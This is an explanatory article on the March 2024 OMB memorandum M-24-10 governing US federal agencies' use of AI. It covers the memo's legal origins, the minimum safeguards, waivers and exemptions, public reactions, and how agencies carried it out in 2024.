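# Kamala Harris's March 2024 announcement of the OMB policy on federal use of AI (memorandum M-24-10)

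## How the policy came about and what Harris announced

On 28 March 2024 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first government-wide rules for how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued them as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to put safeguards around AI that affects people's rights or safety, appoint a chief AI officer, and publish a fuller yearly list of the ways they use AI. The rules applied only to the government's own use of AI, including systems it buys. In April 2025 OMB, by then under President Trump, replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, which kept much of the structure.

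### What an OMB memorandum can do

OMB carries out the president's policies for how the government runs internally. Its management side regularly issues memoranda that agencies must follow on matters such as technology and purchasing. The fullest account of the two AI memoranda is Friedler and Selbst's law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). It is partly an insider's account, since Sorelle Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10.

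The memo is binding only within the government. OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) wrote in a footnote to M-24-10, formally titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". People harmed by an agency's AI therefore get no new legal claim from the memo, though older protections such as the constitutional right to due process still apply.

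Even within the government, OMB did not specify a penalty for noncompliance. Some public commenters on the draft wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and did not want to commit to that one. Because the memorandum was an act of the executive branch alone, a later administration was able to withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

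The use-case inventory, one part of the policy, is older and more firmly established than the memo. It is an agency's public list of the ways it uses AI or plans to. A "use case" is a particular application, such as a model that predicts drug shortages, so one piece of software can account for several entries. Agencies listed over 700 uses in 2023. In the 2025 round, 56 agencies listed 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop has noted that the lists omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, uses that agencies cannot make public, and research that agencies do not mean to put into use. Some of the growth reflects better reporting.

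### The laws and orders behind the memo

The policy's origins are less partisan than the announcement might suggest. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. The order, which the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* reprints alongside the two acts discussed below, set nine principles for AI in government and required each agency to inventory its non-classified, non-sensitive uses every year. Agencies also had to plan either to bring each AI application into line with the order or to retire it. This was an early, weaker version of M-24-10's central rule, since agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, within existing resources.

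The AI in Government Act became law later that month. It required OMB to send agencies a memorandum on acquiring and using AI, with a draft for public comment within 180 days and a final version within 270. Those deadlines fell in June and September 2021, and OMB missed both by more than two years. OMB still had not issued the memo in December 2022, when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act. That act required OMB to consider the principles of Trump's order when writing the memo, and it made the inventories a statutory requirement.

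The policy came directly from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden ordered OMB to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. He pointed OMB to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper with no legal force of its own, and to a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

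Friedler and Selbst argue that the Blueprint mattered more than the standards agency's framework. The framework leaves each organisation to decide which risks it cares about, whereas the Blueprint and M-24-10 both name the harms in advance, in closely matching language, and some of their sentences on testing are identical. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and so has some stake in the claim, but a comparison of the texts supports it.

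The main duties in M-24-10 therefore rested on quite different foundations:

| Duty | Main legal source | End date |
|---|---|---|
| OMB issues a memo and updates it every two years | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Updates run to about 2036 |
| Agencies publish plans for complying with the memo | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Tied to each memo or update |
| Agencies keep a public inventory of AI uses | Advancing American AI Act (2022); Executive Order 13960 | About February 2028 under the Act; none in the order |
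| Agencies report the risks of listed uses | M-24-10 | None, but OMB can change it |
| Each agency has a chief AI officer | Executive Order 14110 | None, but a president can revoke it |
| Agencies apply minimum practices or stop using the AI | Executive Order 14110, plus OMB's general powers | None, but a president or OMB can undo it |

In the 2022 Act, Congress gave OMB 60 days from 23 December 2022 to start requiring inventories, and told it to continue for five years after that. When that period ends, the duty will rest on Executive Order 13960 (2020), which no president had rescinded when Friedler and Selbst wrote in late 2025. OMB still relies on both the Act and the order, and cites them alongside M-25-21 in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

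A commenter challenged the last row of the table, doubting that any statute let OMB order an agency to stop using AI. OMB pointed to three sources: the 2020 Act, a clause in the 2022 Act about ensuring "appropriate use", and its long-standing power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology. The third looks like the strongest. In the 2020 Act, Congress asked OMB to "recommend approaches" and "identify best practices", which is less than a power to shut systems down. The clause in the 2022 Act is in a subsection that is mostly about contracts and expires in December 2027.

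### The draft of November 2023

Harris had already been involved in the administration's AI work for some months. In May 2023 she met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and the administration announced that month that OMB would release for comment a draft policy on agencies' use of AI. A photograph in WHYY's *The White House issued new rules on how government can use AI* shows her watching Biden sign the executive order in October.

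OMB published the draft on 1 November, two days after the signing. Harris announced it while in the United Kingdom for the British government's AI Safety Summit; Washington Technology's *On the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023) pictured her speaking on AI policy at the US Embassy in London. The release of a 26-page draft so soon after the order is fairly good evidence that OMB had started writing well before Biden signed.

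The draft already had the same outline as the final memo. According to the White House's *OMB Releases Implementation Guidance Following President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agencies would appoint chief AI officers, report more about their AI, and apply safeguards to uses that affect rights or safety. Large agencies would also set up AI governance boards of senior officials.

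OMB took comments until 5 December and received 208 submissions. Its most consequential change in response was to move the deadline for agencies to put the minimum practices in place from 1 August to 1 December 2024. Many commenters had thought the August date too soon, partly because OMB had yet to issue its separate rules on buying AI. The new deadline fell after the presidential election and seven weeks before the change of administration.

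Commenters also worried about waivers, which are written decisions by a chief AI officer to excuse a particular use of AI from one or more of the minimum practices. Some wanted time limits, and others wanted no waivers at all. OMB kept waivers but required chief AI officers to certify every year that each one was still valid and to publish a summary of each with its justification.

Several other changes altered what the rules would cover:

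- OMB revised its lists of uses that agencies must presume to affect rights or safety, and moved them to an appendix so that it could update them more easily. It added biometric identification of criminal suspects, missing persons and victims, and the scanning of crowds in public places to pick out individuals.
- It spelled out exceptions to people's right to opt out of an AI-enabled decision, for instance where an agency uses the AI solely to detect fraud or investigate a crime.
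- It dropped any expectation that agencies gather new demographic data to test for bias, and asked them to work with data they could readily get.
- It made clear that criticism from affected groups would not by itself oblige an agency to shut a system down. The agency would have to conclude that the use did more harm than good.

The draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023) exempted AI that forms part of a national security system, along with agencies' regulation of other people's AI. The final version also exempted basic and applied research, unless the aim is an application for the agency itself. But it called for more disclosure as well. The draft had asked the Defense Department to give OMB overall figures on AI uses outside the inventory, while the final memo told agencies to release such figures to the public.

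OMB turned down most of the larger requests. Commenters had proposed banning predictive policing, emotion recognition and other uses, but OMB refused to ban any, saying that agencies must already avoid AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. It kept the exemption for national security systems, saying that Biden's order required it. It also refused to extend the rules to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes, which matters because many people deal with federal benefits through a state office. For those programmes, the final memo only encourages agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set criteria for awarding money.

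### The press call

Biden's order had given OMB 150 days to issue the memo, and OMB released it on the last day, Thursday 28 March. Harris and Young briefed reporters by telephone on Wednesday, under an embargo that lifted the next day. Young called the policy the first to require agencies to adopt "concrete safeguards" for AI that could affect the public's rights or safety, according to Washington Technology's *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024).

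In short remarks transcribed by the White House, Harris presented the policy as a follow-up to her London speech and announced "three new binding requirements". First, agencies would have to verify that their AI tools do not endanger people's rights or safety. For example, she said, a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients would first have to show that the AI did not produce racially biased diagnoses. Second, agencies would publish a list of their AI systems online every year, with an assessment of the risks and how they were managing those risks. Third, each agency would name a chief AI officer with the authority to oversee all the AI it used, and Harris stressed the word "all".

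The safeguards were the main change, since no earlier policy had required agencies to follow specific practices or stop using the AI. The yearly list dated from Trump's 2020 order, and M-24-10 added the information on risk. Harris did not mention the exceptions, the largest of which were the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Biden had already ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and some of the officers had been meeting as a council since December. The memo defined the job and gave agencies 60 days to fill it.

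Harris said that computer scientists, civil rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders had helped to shape the requirements. She and Biden also intended the rules as "a model for global action", a phrase quoted in Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024). She called on other countries to put the public interest first in their own governments' use of AI, though an OMB memorandum cannot bind other governments.

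### What the fact sheet added

The White House fact sheet released with the memo, *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions*, covered more than the call. It included everyday examples of the safeguards, such as that air travellers would still be able to refuse facial recognition at security checkpoints without losing their place in line.

The administration also made promises that were not in the memo. It said it would hire 100 AI professionals by the summer of 2024 and announced a career fair for 18 April. It also cited the president's budget request for $5 million, which needed approval from Congress, to expand a government-wide AI training programme that had drawn over 4,800 participants the year before. The fact sheet also gave a deadline of 27 May 2024 for every large agency to have a governance board. Four departments already had one: Defense, Veterans Affairs, State,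 and Housing and Urban Development.

The administration also announced a formal request for information on how the government should buy AI responsibly. M-24-10 contained only recommendations on purchasing, because Congress had provided for contracts separately in the 2022 Act. In September 2024, OMB told agencies in a second memorandum, M-24-18, to make sure that the AI they buy meets M-24-10's requirements wherever its use affects rights or safety.

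## What the memo required of agencies

From 1 December 2024, M-24-10's central rule required agencies to apply a set of safeguards, called the minimum practices, to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or to stop using it. Much of the rest of the memo covered which AI fell under that rule, who decided, and what agencies had to publish.

### Which agencies and systems the memo covered

The memo applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which neither Trump's 2020 order nor Biden's 2023 order had covered. Young used a broad definition of AI from an earlier defence act and added that no system was too simple to count, so the memo covered even a basic statistical model that had learned from past cases. The definition excluded software that only follows human-written rules, such as a long list of if-then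 statements.

The exemptions varied in how much they excused:

- AI that formed part of a national security system was outside the memo altogether. Some commenters feared that agencies would use this label to shield law enforcement or immigration tools, and OMB replied that federal law limits which systems can carry it.
- Intelligence agencies did not have to apply the minimum practices or publish an inventory, but they did have to appoint a chief AI officer.
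- The Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses one by one. It still had to apply the minimum practices to AI outside its national security and intelligence work, which is easy to miss because summaries often describe the department as exempt.
- Basic and applied research was outside the memo unless its purpose was to develop an AI application for the agency.

### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

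OMB defined AI as rights-impacting if an agency used its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; on equal opportunities, for instance in housing, credit or employment; or on access to critical government services such as healthcare.

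AI was safety-impacting if its output led directly to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety. Safety covered human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. A single use could be both safety-impacting and rights-impacting.

The memo covered AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision affecting someone's rights, but OMB did not define that phrase. The draft, OMB's *AI in Government Memo Public Comment* (2023), had covered AI that was "a basis" for such a decision. A risk score that an official read alongside ten other documents would probably have counted under the draft, but the agency could argue that it did not count under the final wording. OMB made the change after some commenters complained that the draft definitions would catch harmless uses, but the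 new wording also left out some AI that OMB considered risky. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB recognised that AI can cause harm even when it only informs a human decision.

The draft had also counted effects on communities, but the final definition required a decision about a specific individual or entity. That arguably leaves out a tool that predicts which neighbourhoods will have more crime, even though OMB required agencies to presume that crime forecasting was rights-impacting.

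### The presumed uses, and how to rebut the presumption

Appendix I of the memo lists 14 purposes for which agencies had to presume that AI affected safety, and 14 for which they had to presume that it affected rights. The safety list includes controlling the safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids, moving vehicles autonomously, detecting weapons, and deciding whether to summon first responders. The rights list includes facial recognition by police, risk assessments in immigration cases, screening job applicants and tenants, detecting benefits fraud, and inferring people's emotions.

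The lists were not exhaustive, so agencies also had to check every other current or planned use against the definitions. Commenters had suggested a complete list, or tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected the complete list because agencies do too many different things and a tool's risk depends heavily on context. It called its own method "more streamlined" than tiers.

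The presumption covered somewhat more AI than the definitions did. It applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and a tool can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. For such a tool, the chief AI officer could issue a written determination that the use did not meet the definitions and so did not need the minimum practices.

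A determination had to rest on a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context. The chief AI officer had to consult other relevant officials but could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence. The officer also had to reconsider it if conditions changed significantly. Every year the agency had to certify that its determinations were still valid and publish a summary of each, unless the law prevented this. The draft had required only the report to OMB.

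Agencies did not need OMB's approval for a determination. If a use was on neither list, the agency could conclude without a formal determination that it fell outside both categories, and the public would see only the word "neither" in the inventory.

### The minimum practices

There were 15 minimum practices. Nine applied to both categories and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI.

Agencies had to complete the first three before using the AI, or by the deadline if they were already using it. The first was an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, its expected benefit, who it might harm and how it could fail. The agency also had to assess the quality of the data behind the system. If a vendor would not provide its training data, the agency could rely on a sufficiently detailed description. Where the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, OMB wrote that the agency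 "should not" use the AI, which is slightly weaker than the "must" it used for most of the requirements.

Next, the agency had to test the AI in conditions as close as possible to those in which it would operate. Agencies often buy AI without access to its code. In such cases, they could query the system and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and get back the results. The second option seems weak, since the vendor would be testing its own product.

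The third practice was an independent evaluation of the assessment and the test results. The reviewer had to be someone not directly involved in developing the system, but could work for the same agency and could even be its chief AI officer.

The other six practices for both categories continued for as long as the agency used the AI:

- The agency had to monitor the system for declining performance and for changes in its effects on rights and safety.
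- At least once a year, and after any significant modification, people had to review the risks and repeat the real-world testing. An official from outside the system's development and operation had to take part in the oversight.
- When new risks appeared, the agency had to reduce them. If it could not bring them down to an acceptable level, it had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable.
- Staff who operated the AI needed training, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over contrary evidence.
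- The agency had to identify decisions that the AI could not make without additional human oversight. Where no person could step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe.
- The agency had to describe the AI in plain language in its public inventory, and tell people when a service they were using relied on AI that was likely to affect them.

Before using rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check it for discrimination. It had to record whether the system used data on characteristics such as race or age, or other data that could stand in for them, as a postcode can for race. It had to test whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made outcomes less equitable. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using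 the AI for decisions. It also had to keep monitoring for discrimination after the system went into use.

Agencies also had to consult affected communities while designing, developing and using the AI. They could do this through methods such as user testing, public hearings, requests for comment or talks with unions.

The last three practices gave individuals some recourse. Agencies had to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and tell them about any right to appeal. Where practicable, agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative and offer human review to anyone who contested the outcome, which they could do through an existing appeals process. OMB did not require agencies to explain fully how a model reached its output, because that is often technically impossible, but they still had to meet any existing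 legal duty to explain their decisions.

### Extensions, waivers and exclusions

The memo gave agencies two main ways to keep using AI after 1 December 2024 if it did not meet all the minimum practices. One was an extension of up to one year, which an agency could request from OMB for a particular use. The agency had to explain why it could not comply in time, what it was doing about the risks meanwhile, and how it would eventually comply. OMB said it would not renew extensions. The draft memo had set no maximum length for them.

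The other was a waiver, which the chief AI officer could grant without OMB's approval. It could excuse a particular use from one or more practices on either of two grounds: that complying would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights at greater risk, or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's "critical" operations. The officer needed a written risk assessment and, as with determinations, could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. A waiver had no expiry date, but the officer had to recertify it every year.

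The second ground is easier to interpret broadly because OMB did not define "unacceptable" or "critical". The chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

OMB also excluded two activities from the minimum practices: trying out a product solely to decide whether to buy it, and running AI under controlled conditions to carry out the tests the memo required. Neither exclusion covered ordinary use on the public.

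### Officers, boards and public reporting

The chief AI officer was responsible for most of this work. The memo lists 21 duties for the role, from advising the head of the agency to maintaining the inventory. Agencies could appoint an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. Some commenters wanted this to be temporary, but OMB kept the option because agencies vary so much in size and budget. Worthington (2024), who wrote *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, was both chief AI officer and chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

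There was some tension in the chief AI officer's role, because the officer had to promote the benefits of AI inside and outside the agency and also decide on waivers and determinations. The main internal check was the AI governance board, which the memo required only of the large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act. The deputy secretary or equivalent had to chair the board, which had to meet at least twice a year and include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, legal matters and budgets, among other areas.

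The main deadlines were as follows:

| Duty | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | Every agency | 27 May 2024 (60 days) |
| Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies | 27 May 2024 (60 days) |
| Publish a plan for complying with the memo, or state that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to | Every agency | 24 September 2024 (180 days), then every two years until 2036 |
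| Request any extensions | Agencies that needed them | Before 15 October 2024 in the memo; by that date in later instructions |
| Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI | All except intelligence agencies | 1 December 2024 |
| Publish summaries of determinations and waivers | All except intelligence agencies | 1 December 2024, then yearly |
| Submit the AI use-case inventory | All except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | 16 December 2024 for the first round, then yearly |
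| Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | 28 March 2025 (365 days) |

The inventory date comes from OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), issued that August. In it, OMB told agencies to include both current and planned uses, to keep retired uses on the list, and to lean towards inclusion when in doubt. Agencies could withhold an entry from the public where the law or government-wide policy required it, but not to avoid embarrassment or because the public never dealt with the system. They had to publish overall figures for the uses they withheld.

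OMB added 13 questions about rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, on matters such as testing, independent evaluation and opt-outs. It asked for written answers to only two, on the key risks and on disparities between groups. The rest were multiple choice, so the public could see whether an agency said it had tested a system but would usually not learn the results.

Finally, agencies had to release custom-built code for the AI they were using, including models, as open-source software. They could withhold code if laws or contracts restricted its release, or if releasing it posed an identifiable risk to security, privacy, public safety or the agency's own work. The requirement little affected off-the-shelf products because it covered only custom-developed code.

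### The hospital example under the rules

When Harris gave the example of AI in a veterans' hospital, VA was already using an AI diagnostic tool. Worthington (2024) told Congress in February that the department had deployed GI Genius, which helps doctors spot precancerous polyps during a colonoscopy, at 106 facilities and used it in over 100,000 procedures.

Appendix I's lists of presumed rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses both include diagnosis and the medical functions of devices, in identical wording. VA therefore had to presume that a diagnostic tool such as GI Genius was both, and to apply all 15 practices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised GI Genius, but M-24-10 did not exempt authorised devices.

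The chief AI officer could have tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that the doctor makes the diagnosis and the tool's output is not a principal basis for it. That argument has some merit for a tool that only points out possible polyps, but VA does not seem to have relied on it much. According to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), the department reported most of the government's uses in these categories, and a spokesperson said that a large proportion of VA's AI uses were FDA-cleared devices.

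If the presumption stood, VA would first have to write an impact assessment. It might measure the tool's benefit by how many more precancerous polyps doctors found, and list risks such as doctors looking less carefully once they relied on the tool. VA would then test the tool in its own hospitals, and someone outside the development team would review the results. Because GI Genius was already in use, VA had until 1 December 2024 to complete these steps. A hospital adopting a new tool after that date would have to complete them before using it.

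To check for racial bias, VA would compare the tool's accuracy across groups of patients. If the tool missed more polyps in Black patients than in white patients, VA would have to determine whether the gap amounted to discrimination or harmful bias, or made care less equitable. If so, VA would have to reduce the gap, perhaps by getting the vendor to retrain the model. It would also have to consult veterans, train the doctors, tell patients about the AI, repeat the testing every year, and offer a colonoscopy without the tool where practicable.

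The rules on adverse decisions fit medical diagnosis less well. OMB's examples were denying benefits and flagging a transaction as fraudulent, and it is unclear whether a mistaken diagnosis would count as an adverse decision. A second opinion from a doctor is probably the closest medical equivalent of an appeal.

Classifying the project as research would not necessarily have exempted it from these duties. In VA's compliance plan, Worthington treated most AI research as outside the memo, but applied both the memo and the research rules to prospective studies with real-world effects. Both would presumably have applied to a trial in which the tool influenced patients' care.

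### How Harris's wording compares with the text

Harris said that the hospital would first have to "demonstrate that AI does not produce racially biased diagnoses", according to the White House's *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo required only that an agency look for significant disparities and mitigate harmful ones, not prove that no bias remained, and a chief AI officer could waive even these duties on the two grounds above. Agencies only had to use data they could readily get, so a hospital with poor records of patients' race might have managed only a partial check. The memo went further than Harris's example by covering all demographic groups and requiring monitoring after the tool was in use.

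The health example in the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) also went beyond the memo. It described a person overseeing the process to verify the results of diagnostic tools. The memo left each agency to identify which decisions needed additional human oversight and did not specifically require a doctor to check every result.

The memo gave an agency's chief AI officer primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI and managing its risks. Harris's claim that the officer would oversee "all" of an agency's AI was therefore roughly right within the memo's scope. But the memo did not cover national security systems or most research, and other officials kept their existing powers.

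The yearly public list also differed somewhat from Harris's description. The memo required agencies to list uses of AI rather than systems, and to answer detailed questions about risk only for uses they had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. For other uses, the list would mainly describe the AI's purpose, expected benefits and outputs, with some technical details for uses further along in development.

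## Reactions to the memo and how agencies carried it out in 2024

Civil-rights and privacy groups mostly welcomed M-24-10, but objected that agencies could exempt themselves from its safeguards. Business groups and some technologists worried that the safeguards would delay useful AI. By January 2025 agencies had named officers and published plans far more reliably than under earlier orders. They were slower to put the safeguards in place, and OMB gave them extra time for 206 uses of AI.

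### The objection that agencies could excuse themselves

The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the safeguards "much-needed checks" but said that agencies had too much leeway to opt out of them. It wanted agencies to issue waivers only in exceptional circumstances and OMB to review and challenge them. Amos Toh, a lawyer there, told Federal News Network that agencies should never be able to waive the impact assessment, though in an emergency they could do a short one first and a fuller one later. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, had pressed Biden to close the waiver loophole because it feared misuse in immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025).

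After receiving comments on the draft, OMB responded by requiring agencies to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. The summaries let the public learn about a waiver once the chief AI officer has granted it. OMB did not explain why it left the decision entirely to the agency.

Agencies also decided for themselves whether their AI fell under the rules. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for stricter oversight of these decisions and a broader test than whether the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB had argued that risk depends on context, which is a fair reason to let agencies judge first but doesn't explain why no one else had to check their judgement.

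On national security, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the memo "an important step, but only a step". It objected that intelligence agencies were bringing AI into decisions about whom to watch and whom to kill, without specific rules. OMB replied that Biden's order required the memo to exempt national security systems, and it promised separate rules for them. Biden issued those rules in October 2024, but they did not require agencies to tell the public how they used AI.

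The Policing Project, which works on police accountability, was pleased that the memo bound federal law enforcement, since police often get special exemptions from such rules. But its *White House AI Policy* (2024) warned that police agencies might use the national security exemption to hide ordinary police work. The group also regretted that the memo did not cover state and local forces, which do most policing, and thought the White House should have explored using federal grants as leverage over them.

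Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told NPR, in a report that WHYY carried, that it was unclear what testing the memo required and who in government had the expertise to approve a system. OMB planned for the council of chief AI officers to share templates, examples and technical advice on testing. That might help clarify what testing was required, but it might help less with finding people qualified to approve systems.

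### The fear of delay and paperwork

Most of the warnings about delay concerned the November 2023 draft. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and five other academics and former officials objected to applying the same minimum practices to every government benefits or services programme. In their Stanford RegLab comment (2024), they supported more resources for AI governance but wanted most of the money to go to talent inside government. Ho said parts of the draft might end up "tying innovation up in red tape", according to Government Executive's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023).

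OMB narrowed the definitions but kept a single list of practices. It argued that the work would vary with the use, since testing a tool that summarises news articles is quite different from testing one that summarises veterans' applications for benefits. That answers part of Ho's objection, but an agency would still have to go through every practice for a fairly minor benefits tool unless it could show that the tool fell outside the definitions.

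The U.S. Chamber of Commerce doubted that agencies could keep up with posting every AI use each year. Congress had required this inventory by law, but OMB chose to ask for much more detail. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the number of data fields per entry rose from 17 to 54.

In a comment, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, urged "a light touch". It argued that if an agency holds back translation software because people trust human translators more, many people may get no translation at all. Under M-24-10, a chief AI officer could in such cases waive a practice that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

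The Foundation for American Innovation's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* went further, warning that the new boards and officers would "police phantom risks, like bias or discrimination", and that slow approval processes would become entrenched. OMB gave agencies four more months to comply and promised shared templates, but it did not accept that the risks were imaginary. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, expected the memo to speed up adoption because hesitant agencies would now know they were allowed to use AI.

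### Where agencies started from

Agencies had done poorly with earlier AI requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined agencies' AI inventories for fiscal 2022. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported AI uses, but only five of them gave comprehensive information for each one, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not saying whether a system was in use yet. Two agencies listed things that turned out not to be AI.

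Those inventories contained about 1,200 uses, and agencies were running about 200 of them. The total is higher than the roughly 700 listed publicly for 2023, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth. GAO made 35 recommendations, and 15 of them were for agencies to fix their inventories. GAO later checked DHS's 2023 list and still found gaps.

### Officers, boards and compliance plans

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, an independent Stanford study by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), drew on public sources up to 20 October 2024 and interviews with some chief AI officers. It found that all 24 CFO Act agencies had named an officer, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 staff. Only 80 of the 266 agencies and sub-agencies in the study had publicly named one, though many of the rest were parts of larger departments and may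 not have needed their own.

Of those 80 officers, 71 already had another senior job, most often chief information officer. Some told the researchers this was practical, given tight deadlines and budgets. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a full-time role, since questions from Congress and the press alone could take up much of their time. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. One interviewee thought the officers' council had too little knowledge of AI.

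All 24 CFO Act agencies published compliance plans that described a governance board, five of them a few weeks after the September deadline. Of the 11 other large agencies, six published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, bringing the total to 30 of 35, or 86%. Only five of 40 agencies had published the AI plans required by a 2019 Trump order.

The plans varied a lot. Nextgov reported that VA wrote an internal guide to the two regulated categories. The guide classed representative uses of AI as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or neither, and gave a reason for each. The State Department required a person to review everything that generative AI produced, whatever the audience. The Social Security Administration blocked most staff from using outside generative AI services.

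Some agencies also complained in their plans. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and the Treasury said that federal definitions of AI had kept changing since the memo. Budget figures give some support to the complaint about funding. According to Wang and colleagues, 65% of agencies had not asked for any specific AI funding for fiscal 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's work, perhaps enough to pay one or two people.

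### The 2024 inventory

OMB released the first version of its combined 2024 inventory in mid-December. It listed 1,757 AI uses from 37 agencies, including 227 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. By 23 January 2025, the inventory had grown to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, with 351 in those two categories, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024).

Three departments that filed late, Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66) and Education (54), account for 360 of the 376 additions. Regulated uses rose by 124, the same number that Justice reported. The December figures, which many news reports used, therefore left out the Justice Department, which includes the FBI.

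| Agency | AI uses listed | Rights- or safety-impacting |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 |
| Justice | 240 | 124 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 |
| Interior | 180 | 0 |
| All 41 agencies | 2,133 | 351 |

VA and Justice together account for about three-quarters of the regulated uses. Health and Human Services listed more AI uses than any other agency but classified only four as regulated. The agencies' different missions probably explain part of this gap, since VA runs hospitals. But agencies classified their own systems, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cautions that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail.

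### How many uses met the safeguards on time

OMB does not appear to have published how many uses met all the minimum practices by 1 December 2024. *AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), gives the closest figures. As of 16 December, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the regulated uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way for people to appeal or opt out. Agencies supplied this information themselves, and the figures predate the Justice Department's filing.

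Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but there were 206, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). If all 206 were for uses in the final list of 351 regulated uses, nearly three in five had an extension. The share can't be calculated from the December count of 227 regulated uses, because that count left out some of the uses with extensions. DHS alone had at least 29 uses in it without an extension, so at most 198 of the 227 could have had one. The missing uses may have belonged to Justice.

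Agencies most often asked for more time to complete independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and write impact assessments. Yet Martorana reported high completion rates for two of those three, possibly because agencies had to request extensions by 15 October and finished some of the work in the following two months. When deciding whether to grant an extension, OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plan for managing the risks in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services. OMB doesn't seem to have said how many requests it refused.

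There also doesn't seem to be a government-wide count of waivers, or of systems that agencies shut down because they could not comply. Agencies had to post waiver summaries on their own websites, so anyone wanting a total would have had to collect them one by one.

### What happened at Homeland Security

DHS gave an unusually full account of its decisions. In *AI at DHS*, its chief AI officer, Hysen (2024), reported 39 regulated uses, of which 29 were in operation. OMB's table lists 34 regulated uses, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Twenty-four of the 29 uses in operation met the minimum practices, and the other five had extensions. Hysen issued no waivers for systems in operation.

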